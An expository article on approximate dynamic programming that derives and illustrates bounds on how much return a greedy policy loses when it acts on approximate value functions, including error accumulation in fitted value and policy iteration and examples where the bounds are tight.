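# Error bounds in approximate dynamic programming and what a near-optimal value guarantees

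## Values, policies and the two meanings of near-optimal

Dynamic programming solves decision problems that unfold in steps. It gives every situation a value, which is the reward a decision-maker can still expect to collect from there, and then picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and later value. Richard Bellman developed the method in the 1950s, and much of control engineering, operations research and reinforcement learning (machine learning from rewards) is based on it. Exact dynamic programming needs a full description of the problem and enough computing time to go through every situation, but neither is available for most practical problems. Approximate dynamic programming uses estimated values instead, and its central theorems bound how much reward a decision-maker loses by acting on estimates that are somewhat wrong.

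People often summarise such a bound by calling the resulting behaviour near-optimal. This can mean two different things, and in rare situations one can be true while the other is false. Both claims use the same few definitions.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A starting distribution μ gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. A policy π gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state, including states it never reaches.

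The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Comparing an error with this maximum helps show whether the error is large.

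The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a traveller on a grid who earns 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. The value of each cell is γ^d, where d is the number of steps the policy takes to reach the goal from that cell, so the best policy takes the shortest path.

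Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be the highest value achievable from s after first taking action a. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, credits David Blackwell with proving in 1965 that in a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single policy with no randomness and no memory is optimal from every starting state. Such a policy takes the action with the highest Q* in each state. The policy that instead takes the action with the highest value under some other function Q is the greedy policy for Q. A central question in approximate dynamic programming is how good the greedy policy is when Q is only close to Q*.

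### Exact value iteration and exact policy iteration

The Bellman operator T takes one function Q and produces another by looking a single step ahead:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. T also pulls any two functions closer together, and the proof takes one line:

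|(TQ)(s,a) − (TQ′)(s,a)| = γ |Σ P(s′|s,a) [max Q(s′,·) − max Q′(s′,·)]| ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖∞

Here ‖Q − Q′‖∞ is the largest absolute difference between the two functions over all states and actions. The inequality holds because the rewards cancel, the maxima of two functions never differ by more than the largest difference between the functions, and an average never exceeds the largest value being averaged. Mathematicians call this property contraction.

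Value iteration starts from any Q₀ and applies T repeatedly. Because T is a γ-contraction, the largest distance from Q* after k rounds is at most γᵏ times its initial value. In practice, as the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes, the algorithm stops when two successive functions differ by less than a chosen tolerance and returns the greedy policy.

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, works on policies instead. It evaluates the current policy exactly, by solving a system of one linear equation per state, and then switches to the greedy policy for the resulting values. The switch never lowers the value of any state, and it raises at least one unless the policy was already optimal. Since a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, policy iteration ends at an exact optimum. Rawat ran both methods on an economic growth model with 1,000 states and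 γ = 0.96. Value iteration took 567 rounds to reach a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, and policy iteration took 11. Each round of policy iteration takes more computation, but it still finished in under a second, while value iteration took about 30 seconds.

Value iteration can produce functions that are not the value function of any policy, as happens in a much smaller problem from the same survey. An engine has low or high mileage, and its owner either keeps or replaces it. The best policy keeps it at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, with values of 5.34 and 4.31 in the two states. Replacing it every time is worth −5 in both. When Rawat started value iteration from these values of −5, none of the first thirteen functions it produced was the value function of a policy. Policy iteration from the same start produced only value functions of policies and finished after two improvements.

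An estimated value function is distinct from the value of the policy that acts on it. The value error, ε, is the distance between the estimate and its target. The performance loss in state s, V*(s) − V^π(s), is the return lost by following the policy π from s instead of an optimal policy. The theorems relate the value error to the performance loss.

### Where approximation enters

Limited data is one source of error. An algorithm that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't compute the sum inside T, so it has to estimate it from recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′). The other main source is representation. A table with one entry per state works well for 1,000 states, but it is impractical for the conversational agent that Agarwal and colleagues give as an example of an MDP, where the state is the whole transcript so far. Practitioners therefore pick a restricted class of functions,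 such as neural networks of a fixed shape, and search within it. Sometimes the greedy step is inexact too. *Contract2Reach* (2026), which uses neural networks to work out which states a controlled system can reach, keeps separate error terms for the value update and the choice of action.

Fitted Q-iteration is value iteration under these limits. In the version that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, set out, each round has three steps:

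1. Draw n transitions (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, sᵢ′) from a fixed sampling distribution.
2. Compute a target for each, yᵢ = rᵢ + γ max Qₖ(sᵢ′,a), using the current function Qₖ.
3. Take as Qₖ₊₁ the function in the class with the smallest mean squared distance from the targets.

For a given state and action, the expected target is (TQₖ)(s,a). With unlimited data and a function class that contains TQₖ, the regression in step 3 reproduces a round of value iteration. Otherwise the new function differs from TQₖ by some value error, and the next round starts from that function.

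The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the best-known relative of this procedure. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where a neural network learned to play 1980s video games from screen images. They used the same architecture and training procedure for every game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), however, a network trained for one game could not play another well. DQN stores past transitions in a large memory and trains on random batches from it. It also computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network, updated only at intervals.

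According to Fan and colleagues, the training loss contains a noise term from the randomness of the targets. Without the frozen copy, this term changes with the parameters being trained, so lowering the loss is not the same as lowering the Bellman residual δ, the amount by which Q changes when T is applied to it. With the copy held fixed, each stretch of training approximates one step of value iteration. Their account idealises DQN by replacing the memory with fresh independent samples and assuming that training finds the best fit in the class. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) interprets DQN the same way but acknowledges that in practice gradient descent finds that best fit only approximately.

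Restricting the function class can make a fitted method diverge, not just add a little error each round. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, recall a 1996 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showing that this can happen even when the method evaluates only one fixed policy, has infinite data, minimises exactly, and uses a class that has one adjustable parameter and contains the correct value function.

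Value estimates can diverge even with two states. Let state 1 lead to state 2 and state 2 lead back to itself, with no rewards, so that both true values are zero. Let the function class assign θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, so that θ = 0 gives the exact values. If the current parameter is θₖ, the target in both states is 2γθₖ, and the least-squares fit with equal weights is θₖ₊₁ = 1.2γθₖ. At γ = 0.99, the estimate grows by about 19% every round. The exact Bellman step reduces the largest error from 2θₖ to 2γθₖ, but the regression then increases it to 2.4γθₖ because least squares minimises the average squared error, not the largest error.

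### Largest error and average error

The largest error of an estimate, ‖Q − Q*‖∞, is its error at the worst state and action. A weighted average error is taken over a distribution ν, usually the one that generated the data. For an error f, the general form is ‖f‖p,ν = (E_ν |f|^p)^(1/p), which is the mean absolute error for p = 1 and the root mean square error for p = 2. The two kinds of measure can differ greatly. As an example, a hypothetical warehouse robot has γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so its true values lie between 0 and 100. For simplicity, each state has one error figure.

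| State | Share of the data | Value error | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Crowded crossing | 0.00999 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Edge of the loading dock | 0.00001 | 80 | 0.0008 |
| Loading dock with its barrier missing | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| **All states** | 1 | **largest: 95** | **mean: 0.0117** |

The mean error is about 0.01 on a scale of 100. The root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily, is also small, at about 0.25. Changing the error in the last row would not affect either figure, because that row has zero weight.

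Jiang and Xie point out that the classical results are hard to use in large state spaces because they take the largest error as their input, while regression controls only the much weaker weighted average. In small problems one can check the largest error directly. Rawat did so for the two-state engine and found a mean largest error over ten runs of 0.029 for fitted Q-iteration and 0.082 for DQN, though the two methods had different amounts of training data. That check requires a list of every state and its true value, which nobody has for all the screens of a video game.

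A large value error does not necessarily produce a bad action. If the robot's estimates at the edge of the dock are 80 too high for every action, its greedy choice there stays the same, but if only the estimate for driving forward is 80 too high, the robot may well drive off the dock.

### Two claims under one name

The weaker sense of near-optimal concerns the policy's average result from the usual starting states. The return gap is

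Δ = E_{s∼μ} [V*(s) − V^π(s)]

and a policy is near-optimal in this sense if Δ is small. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) bounds a loss of this kind, averaged over whatever distribution of states is of interest. The stronger sense is a uniform bound: V*(s) − V^π(s) stays below some small number in every state s, including those the policy never visits. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* use "policy loss" for this largest loss over all states.

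Agarwal and colleagues use both senses in their textbook. For exact value iteration, they prove a uniform bound, which limits the loss in every state. At γ = 0.99, their formula guarantees a loss of at most 1, out of a possible 100, after about 990 rounds. For a fitted method that learns from a fixed dataset, they bound the loss averaged over starting states.

A uniform bound implies a small return gap, since an average cannot exceed its largest term, but a small return gap does not guarantee a small loss in every state. In the engine example, two policies both keep a high-mileage engine, but the first also keeps a low-mileage engine while the second replaces it. A high-mileage engine that is kept stays at high mileage, so if every episode starts there, both policies earn exactly 2.0 and no number of episodes can distinguish them. At low mileage, which neither policy ever reaches from that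 start, the first loses 1.89 against the optimum and the second loses 10.34.

A state that matters for safety may be so rare that it hardly affects the average return, or it may be absent from training altogether. A wrong action there may also be irreversible. A uniform bound covers such states, but it limits only the loss of reward, so it rules out a harmful action only if the reward function penalises the harm heavily enough. The safety implications of any theorem about approximate values therefore depend on whether it bounds the return gap or the loss in every state, and on what that bound implies about the policy's action in a state where a mistake would be serious.

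## Bounds on acting greedily with an approximate value function

In the early 1990s, researchers who replaced tables of values with neural networks didn't know whether small errors in the values could make a policy arbitrarily bad. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that they can't, as long as the values are nearly right in every state. Write Ṽ for the approximate value function and π for its greedy policy. The theorem is a uniform bound:

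If |V*(s) − Ṽ(s)| ≤ ε in every state s, then V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ) in every state s.

The greedy policy here uses one-step lookahead. In each state it takes the action with the highest r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Ṽ(s′), where the rewards and transition probabilities are exact and only the next-state values are approximate. Singh and Yee credit the result to Dimitri Bertsekas, whose 1987 textbook contains the slightly looser bound 2ε/(1 − γ). The theorem applies to one finished estimate and doesn't cover how its error built up over rounds of training.

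### Proof

Since there are finitely many states, some state z has the largest loss, L. Let a be an optimal action in z, and let b be the greedy policy's action there.

1. The greedy policy takes b because, judged by Ṽ, b looks at least as good as a: r(z,a) + γ Σ P(y|z,a) Ṽ(y) ≤ r(z,b) + γ Σ P(y|z,b) Ṽ(y).
2. Replacing Ṽ with V* changes each side by at most γε. The two sides then become Q*(z,a) and Q*(z,b), so Q*(z,a) − Q*(z,b) ≤ 2γε.
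3. The loss splits into two parts: L = [Q*(z,a) − Q*(z,b)] + [Q*(z,b) − Q^π(z,b)]. The first bracket is the cost of taking b once and acting optimally afterwards, which is at most 2γε. The second is the cost of following π after b. It equals γ times the average loss in the next state, and since no state loses more than L, it is at most γL.
4. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

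A single greedy choice thus loses at most 2γε, but the policy may make an equally bad choice at every later step, and the discounted losses then add up to 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …). Step 2 holds in every state, not only in z, so the greedy policy must take the best action in any state where the action gap is larger than 2γε. If the gap is that large in every state, the policy is exactly optimal. The theorem's bound can therefore be very loose for problems in which the best action is usually much better than the others.

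A shorter proof uses contraction. Let T_π be the Bellman operator for the fixed policy π, which looks one step ahead with π's action instead of the best one. Since π is greedy for Ṽ, T_πṼ equals TṼ, and so

V* − V^π = (TV* − TṼ) + (T_πṼ − T_πV*) + (T_πV* − T_πV^π)

Both operators are γ-contractions, so the three terms are at most γε, γε and γ‖V* − V^π‖∞, which gives the inequality in step 4 again. *Upper bounds on policy loss* attributes this argument to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The argument doesn't require a worst state to exist. Bertsekas's later textbook chapter *Contractive Models* proves the bound from contraction alone, so the bound also holds when there are infinitely many states.

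### Errors in Q, in the rewards and in the choice of action

An algorithm such as DQN acts directly on an estimate Q̃ of Q*, without looking ahead. If Q̃ is within ε of Q* for every state and action, the bound becomes

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The factor γ disappears in step 2, and the rest of the proof is the same. When the policy looks ahead with Ṽ, the error is in the values of the next states, so discounting shrinks it to γε before the actions are compared. A policy that acts greedily on Q̃ compares values that are each wrong by up to ε, so the action it chooses can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε. At γ = 0.99, the two bounds differ by only 1%.

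Singh and Yee also allow for errors in the rewards. If each reward in the one-step lookahead is wrong by up to η, the bound is (2γε + 2η)/(1 − γ). According to *Upper bounds on policy loss*, an imperfect search that chooses actions with one-step lookahead values up to κ below the best adds κ/(1 − γ) to the bound.

### A two-state problem that reaches the bound

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. *Contractive Models* gives a two-state example from a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. In state A, the decision-maker can stay for a reward of −c or go to state B for a reward of 0. State B is absorbing, so the decision-maker never leaves it, and the reward there is always 0. The best policy goes to B at once, so the true value of both states is 0.

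Now let the estimate be +ε at A and −ε at B. Staying looks worth −c + γε, and going looks worth −γε. If c = 2γε, the two are equal, and the greedy policy may stay. It then faces the same estimates at the next step and stays again, forever, at a total loss of

c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the greedy policy loses 1.98 at each step and 198 in total. The example also works without a tie. If c is slightly below 1.98, staying is the only greedy action and the total loss is slightly less than 198.

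The Q bound is tight too. Suppose c = 2ε, and Q̃ overestimates the value of staying by ε and underestimates the value of going by ε. The two actions tie again, and staying forever loses exactly 2ε/(1 − γ). An exercise in the University of Washington's *Homework 1* has students construct a small problem in which the policy loses ε/(1 − γ), half the bound, from every starting state.

| Discount factor γ | Largest return if rewards lie between 0 and 1 | Loss per unit of error in V, 2γ/(1 − γ) | Loss per unit of error in Q, 2/(1 − γ) |
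|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 2,000 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factors are close to twice the largest possible return, so an error of about 0.5 makes the bound as large as that return and therefore uninformative. A loss this large can occur. If the rewards in the example are shifted and rescaled so that staying in A pays 0, while going to B and being in B pay 1 per step, then both states are truly worth 100 at γ = 0.99. Estimates of about 100.5 for A and 99.5 for B are enough to make the greedy policy stay in A and collect nothing.

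To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the largest return, ε must be about 0.005 at any of the three discount factors. At γ = 0.999, this is 1/200,000 of the largest return. The value error must be small compared with the reward from a single step, even though the values are sums of rewards over hundreds of steps.

Looking several steps further ahead improves the bound only slightly when γ is near 1 and the policy replans after every action. Suppose the policy plans m steps exactly, uses Ṽ to value the states it reaches, takes the first action and then plans again. It is greedy for the function T^(m−1)Ṽ, whose error is at most γ^(m−1)ε, so the theorem gives a factor of 2γ^m/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, ten steps of lookahead reduce the factor only from 198 to 181. *Contractive Models* proves a much smaller factor, 2γ^m/(1 − γ^m), for a policy that follows each m-step plan to the end before making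 another. With ten steps and the same γ, this factor is about 19. Such a policy relies on Ṽ a tenth as often, but practitioners typically don't use policies of this kind.

### Worst-case objectives

All of these bounds concern the expected return, in which an unlikely accident counts in proportion to its probability. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended the analysis to minimax problems, where the value of a policy is the return it collects if chance always turns out as badly as it can. The Bellman operator for such a problem replaces the average over next states with a minimum over the next states that are possible:

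(TV)(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ min V(s′)]

The contraction proof also works here. If no value changes by more than some amount, the minimum of the values doesn't either, so the operator is still a γ-contraction. The greedy policy's worst-case return is therefore at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the optimum.

Suppose the warehouse robot has one chance in 100,000 of falling off the dock on a certain route, and a fall reduces the return by 80. The risk of falling lowers the expected return by 0.0008 and the worst-case return by 80. A guarantee of small loss in worst-case return therefore excludes that route whenever a safe route has nearly the same return otherwise. But ε is now the distance to the worst-case value function. If a learner estimates the minimum from recorded transitions that don't include the fall, its estimate may be wrong by about 80 in that state, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

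### Bounds from the Bellman residual

Nobody can compute ε in practice, because it is a distance from V*, and someone who knew V* would have no need for an approximation. Singh and Yee credit Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird with this objection. The usual way around it is to measure the Bellman residual, δ = ‖TṼ − Ṽ‖∞, which depends only on the estimate and on the model of the problem. A bound by Evan Porteus from 1971 connects the two:

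‖V* − Ṽ‖∞ ≤ ‖TV* − TṼ‖∞ + ‖TṼ − Ṽ‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − Ṽ‖∞ + δ

So ε ≤ δ/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee define δ without an absolute value, as the largest amount by which TṼ exceeds Ṽ, but the argument needs the absolute value. If Ṽ is too high by the same amount in every state, it exceeds TṼ everywhere, and their δ would be negative.

Substituting δ/(1 − γ) for ε in the theorem gives a loss of at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800δ at γ = 0.99. A direct argument in the style of Williams and Baird's 1993 report does much better. The operators T and T_π give the same result on Ṽ, so Ṽ has the same residual δ under both. T leaves V* unchanged and T_π leaves V^π unchanged, so by Porteus's argument both V* and V^π lie within δ/(1 − γ) of Ṽ. Applying each operator once more brings them closer to TṼ:

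‖V* − TṼ‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − Ṽ‖∞ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)

‖V^π − TṼ‖∞ ≤ γ‖V^π − Ṽ‖∞ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)

Adding the two lines bounds the loss by 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 198δ at γ = 0.99. The substitution gives a bound 100 times larger because it uses only the distance from Ṽ to V* and ignores that Ṽ is also close to V^π. For a policy that chooses actions directly from Q̃, the same reasoning gives 2δ/(1 − γ), where δ is now the residual of Q̃.

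In the two-state example with ε = 1, one exact Bellman step lowers the estimate at A by 1.99 and raises the estimate at B by 0.01, so δ = 1.99. The substituted bound is about 39,400, the direct bound is 394, and the true loss is 198.

Keeping track of signs closes the remaining gap. Petrik and Zilberstein (2011), in *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, quote Williams and Baird's bound as 2δ/(1 − γ) and note that it halves when Ṽ is at least TṼ in every state. In that case Ṽ is also at least V*, so only the distance from Ṽ down to V^π matters. They also recall that adding a constant to Ṽ does not change its greedy policy, so a shift common to all states should not count as error. Let M and m be the largest and smallest signed values of TṼ(s) − Ṽ(s). Then V* is at most TṼ + γM/(1 − γ) and V^π is at least TṼ + γm/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most γ(M − m)/(1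 − γ). In the example, M − m = 2 and this bound is exactly 198.

Residual bounds also give a stopping tolerance for value iteration. In Seoul National University's *Lecture IX* (2020), the tolerance is τ(1 − γ)/(2γ), where τ is the loss the user will accept. The difference between two successive functions is the residual of the earlier one, so once it falls below the tolerance, the direct bound guarantees that the earlier function's greedy policy loses less than τ. The later function has an even smaller residual, so the guarantee also covers its greedy policy. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, the tolerance is about 0.005.

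The residual bound is harder to use on a large problem. Someone who knows the model can compute TṼ(s) in any one state, but δ is the largest residual over all states. Singh and Yee suggest estimating δ from samples when the model is unknown, but a sample can miss the state with the largest residual. Petrik and Zilberstein show that minimising the residual over a restricted class of functions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

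They also object that bounds on the largest loss ignore where episodes start. For the return gap they derive an exact equation:

Δ = E_{s∼μ} [V*(s) − Ṽ(s)] + Σ u(s) [Ṽ(s) − TṼ(s)]

Here u(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the greedy policy, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ) over all states. In the example, an episode that starts in A makes all 100 discounted visits to A, and the equation gives −1 + 100 × 1.99 = 198. The optimal values are unknown, but they appear only in a term that doesn't depend on Ṽ, so an algorithm can minimise the rest without knowing them. A residual in a state the greedy policy never reaches has zero weight in the sum, though it can still be the δ in the uniform bound.

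### Estimating a policy's loss from samples

Another way to bound the loss works for any policy, however it was obtained. Simulating the policy from a state s estimates V^π(s), which can't exceed V*(s). If U(s) is an upper bound on V*(s), the loss is at most U(s) − V^π(s). *Information Relaxation and Dual Formulation of Controlled Markov Diffusions* (2013) recommends such two-sided bounds for policies from approximate dynamic programming, whose accuracy is generally unknown.

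One way to get an upper bound on V* is to imagine a decision-maker who can see the future. Extra information can't lower the best achievable return, so the average return with foresight is at least V*, though often far above it. If correctly calling a fair coin wins 1, an ordinary bettor expects 0.5 per toss, while one who has seen the result wins 1 every time. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) reviews a method that David Brown and colleagues published in 2010, which tightens the bound by subtracting a penalty that averages zero for anyone without foresight. For the coin, the penalty can be the actual winnings minus the expected winnings, which is 0.5 after a correct call and −0.5 after a wrong one. This averages zero for the ordinary bettor, but the bettor with foresight loses 0.5 every time and is left with 0.5, so the upper bound equals V*.

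Belomestny, Levin and colleagues (2021), in *UVIP*, turn this idea into a form of value iteration that takes any policy π and produces an upper bound U on V*. Each round updates U as follows, where s′ₐ is a next state drawn at random for action a:

U(s) ← E max over a of {r(s,a) + γ[U(s′ₐ) − V^π(s′ₐ) + E V^π(s′ₐ)]}

The maximum is inside the outer expectation, so the procedure picks an action after the outcome of each one is known. The two V^π terms correct for chance in those outcomes, as measured by the policy's own values. If U starts at or above V*, for instance at the largest possible return, it remains at or above V*. If π is optimal, the correction is exact and U converges to V*, so the estimated loss is zero. For other policies, the largest estimated loss can exceed the largest true loss by a factor of at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or 199 at γ = 0.99. A small estimate is therefore good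 evidence that the policy is close to optimal, but a large one may only reflect a loose bound.

Belomestny and colleagues took a policy for a grid of connected rooms and made it act at random half the time in the third room only. The estimated loss rose in that room and changed only slightly in the others, which located the bad behaviour in a way that an average return over episodes could not. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, they judged two policies trained with neural networks to be good but far from optimal. In another grid, with two rooms, computing the upper bound took between 49 and 82 seconds on average, about as long as a standard method took to estimate the policy's own value.

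The method needs to sample next states from any state and action, which is possible with a simulator but not with a fixed log of past behaviour. With finitely many samples, U is an upper bound only up to a statistical margin, and the formula for that margin contains the policy's true largest loss, which is the quantity the method is meant to estimate. In continuous problems, the algorithm computes U at chosen points and interpolates between them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the interpolation error in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points, or 16 times as many for d = 4 and about a thousand for d = 10. In their continuous experiments, Belomestny and colleagues took the points from trajectories of the policy they were evaluating, so the estimated loss in a state far from those trajectories depends on interpolation from states the policy does visit.

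## How errors build up through value and policy iteration

The bounds above take a finished estimate as given. A fitted method makes a new error in every round and carries it into the next, so its final values can be wrong by much more than ε even if each regression is accurate to within ε. In their 1996 book, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that if every round of value iteration or policy iteration adds an error of at most ε in every state, the loss of the resulting policies is in the long run at most 2γε/(1 − γ)².

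### Value iteration with an error in every round

Suppose round k produces V_k = TV_{k−1} + e_k, where the error e_k is at most ε in absolute value in every state. T leaves V* unchanged and is a γ-contraction, so

‖V* − V_k‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − V_{k−1}‖∞ + ε

Each round shrinks the inherited error by a factor γ and adds up to ε. Over k rounds this becomes

‖V* − V_k‖∞ ≤ γᵏ‖V* − V₀‖∞ + ε(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1))

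The first term goes to zero and the sum approaches ε/(1 − γ), which is the value error of the final function. Multiplying this error by 2γ/(1 − γ), the factor from the theorem on greedy policies, gives 2γε/(1 − γ)². The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because errors from past rounds accumulate in the values, and the greedy policy's losses then accumulate over the steps it takes.

| γ | Largest return if rewards lie between 0 and 1 | Value error after many rounds | Bound on the loss | ε at which the bound equals the largest return |
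|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10ε | 180ε | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100ε | 19,800ε | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000ε | 1,998,000ε | 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 when the largest value is 100, ε must be no more than about 0.00005, which is one part in two million of that value.

The starting error also takes more rounds to fade when the discount factor is higher. In the engine problem, Rawat found that exact value iteration brings the largest error below 0.01 after 6 rounds at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 847 at γ = 0.99. The greedy policy was optimal from the second round on, long before the values were close to optimal.

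As with residuals, an error common to all states does no harm. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) therefore measures each round's error by its spread, the largest signed error minus the smallest. The factor is then γ/(1 − γ)² instead of 2γ/(1 − γ)², but errors between −ε and +ε can have a spread of 2ε, so the worst-case bound is the same.

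### A chain of states that reaches the bound

Researchers commonly consider the factor too pessimistic for practical use. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that no analysis of value iteration can improve it without further assumptions. Its example is a chain of states that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had used to prove the same for policy iteration.

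The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 is absorbing and has a reward of 0. In any state i above 1, the decision-maker can move down one state for a reward of 0 or stay and incur a penalty of 2ε(γ + γ² + … + γ^(i−1)). Moving is always optimal, so V* is 0 everywhere.

Value iteration starts from the exact values, and the error in round k is −ε in state k, +ε in state k + 1 and zero elsewhere. After round 1, state 1 looks worth −ε and state 2 looks worth +ε. The next Bellman step carries these errors up the chain, discounted, to states 2 and 3. The new errors of round 2 arrive in the same two states with the same signs, so the estimates there become −(1 + γ)ε and +(1 + γ)ε. After k rounds, state k looks too bad by (1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1))ε and state k + 1 looks too good by the same amount. In state k + 1, moving down then looks exactly as bad as paying the penalty, and the greedy policy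 may stay there forever. Its loss is

2γε(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1))/(1 − γ)

which approaches 2γε/(1 − γ)² as k grows. At γ = 0.99 it is about 12,550ε after 100 rounds.

With ε = 0.005, no penalty exceeds 0.99, so adding 1 to every reward puts all rewards between 0 and 1. Far along the chain, the greedy policy then collects about 1 out of a possible 100, although no round of value iteration was wrong by more than 0.005 in any state. Scherrer's note shows that reaching the bound doesn't require infinitely many states. It gives, for any number of rounds, a problem with one decision in which the bound, including the term for the starting error, holds with equality.

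These examples require each new error to follow the earlier ones up the chain and have the same sign. Regression errors in unrelated places would partly cancel, so the bound describes the worst case and is a poor predictor of the typical error.

### Policy iteration with an error in every evaluation

Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of the current policy π_k as V_k = V^{π_k} + e_k, again with errors of at most ε. It then chooses π_{k+1} to be greedy for V_k. Exact policy iteration never lowers the value of any state, but with errors a new policy can be worse than the old one. The following proof is a special case of one by Scherrer and Lesner.

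1. In every state, V^{π_k} = T_{π_k}V^{π_k} ≤ T_{π_k}V_k + γε ≤ T_{π_{k+1}}V_k + γε ≤ T_{π_{k+1}}V^{π_k} + 2γε. The middle inequality holds because π_{k+1} is greedy for V_k, and the other two exchange V^{π_k} and V_k at a cost of γε each.
2. Let D be the largest drop from V^{π_k} to V^{π_{k+1}} in any state. Since V^{π_{k+1}} equals T_{π_{k+1}}V^{π_{k+1}}, step 1 gives D ≤ 2γε + γD, and therefore D ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).
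3. Let L_k be the largest loss of π_k. The loss of π_{k+1} splits into three parts: (TV* − TV^{π_k}) + (TV^{π_k} − T_{π_{k+1}}V^{π_k}) + (T_{π_{k+1}}V^{π_k} − T_{π_{k+1}}V^{π_{k+1}}). These are at most γL_k, 2γε and γD.
4. Adding them gives L_{k+1} ≤ γL_k + 2γε/(1 − γ). Repeated over many rounds, this inequality brings the loss down to at most 2γε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the inequality is L_{k+1} ≤ 0.99L_k + 198ε. Even if the current policy is optimal, the next one can be worse by up to 198ε, and these losses can build up over successive rounds to 19,800ε.

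If the algorithm estimates Q instead of V, the factor is 2/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 when γ = 0.99. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) proves this bound with an added term for the starting loss, which shrinks as γᵗ after t rounds. If the greedy step is inexact and picks actions that fall short of the best one-step choice by up to κ, the bound becomes (2γε + κ)/(1 − γ)².

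In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) replace the worst error over all rounds with a running total in which each error is multiplied by γ every round, so the effect of a single bad evaluation fades. At γ = 0.99, an error loses half its weight after 69 rounds. This helps when a few intermediate policies are hard to evaluate and the rest are easy, but for errors of constant size their bound is looser than the classical one.

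### Why policies oscillate, and what improves when they settle

The space of value functions divides into regions, each made up of value functions that share a greedy policy. Exact policy iteration moves from the value function of one policy to that of the next, and stops at V*, the only value function that lies in the region of its own policy. With a restricted function class, the algorithm has to replace each exact value function with a nearby member of the class, which may lie in another region. Two policies can then each be greedy with respect to the other's approximate value function, in which case the algorithm alternates between them forever.

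*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example with one decision and no discounting. From state A, going left leads through B and D and earns 0 in total, while going right leads through C and E and earns 2. The function class gives B and E one shared value, and C and D another. The algorithm fits these values only to the states that the current policy visits.

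| State | True value | Estimate while the policy goes left | Estimate while the policy goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (left path) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D (left path) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C (right path) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E (right path) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the policy goes left, the estimated values are 0 for B and 1 for C, so the greedy step switches the policy to right. When the policy goes right, the estimates are 3 for B and 2 for C, so the greedy step switches it back to left. In both cases the estimates are exact in every state the policy visits after A.

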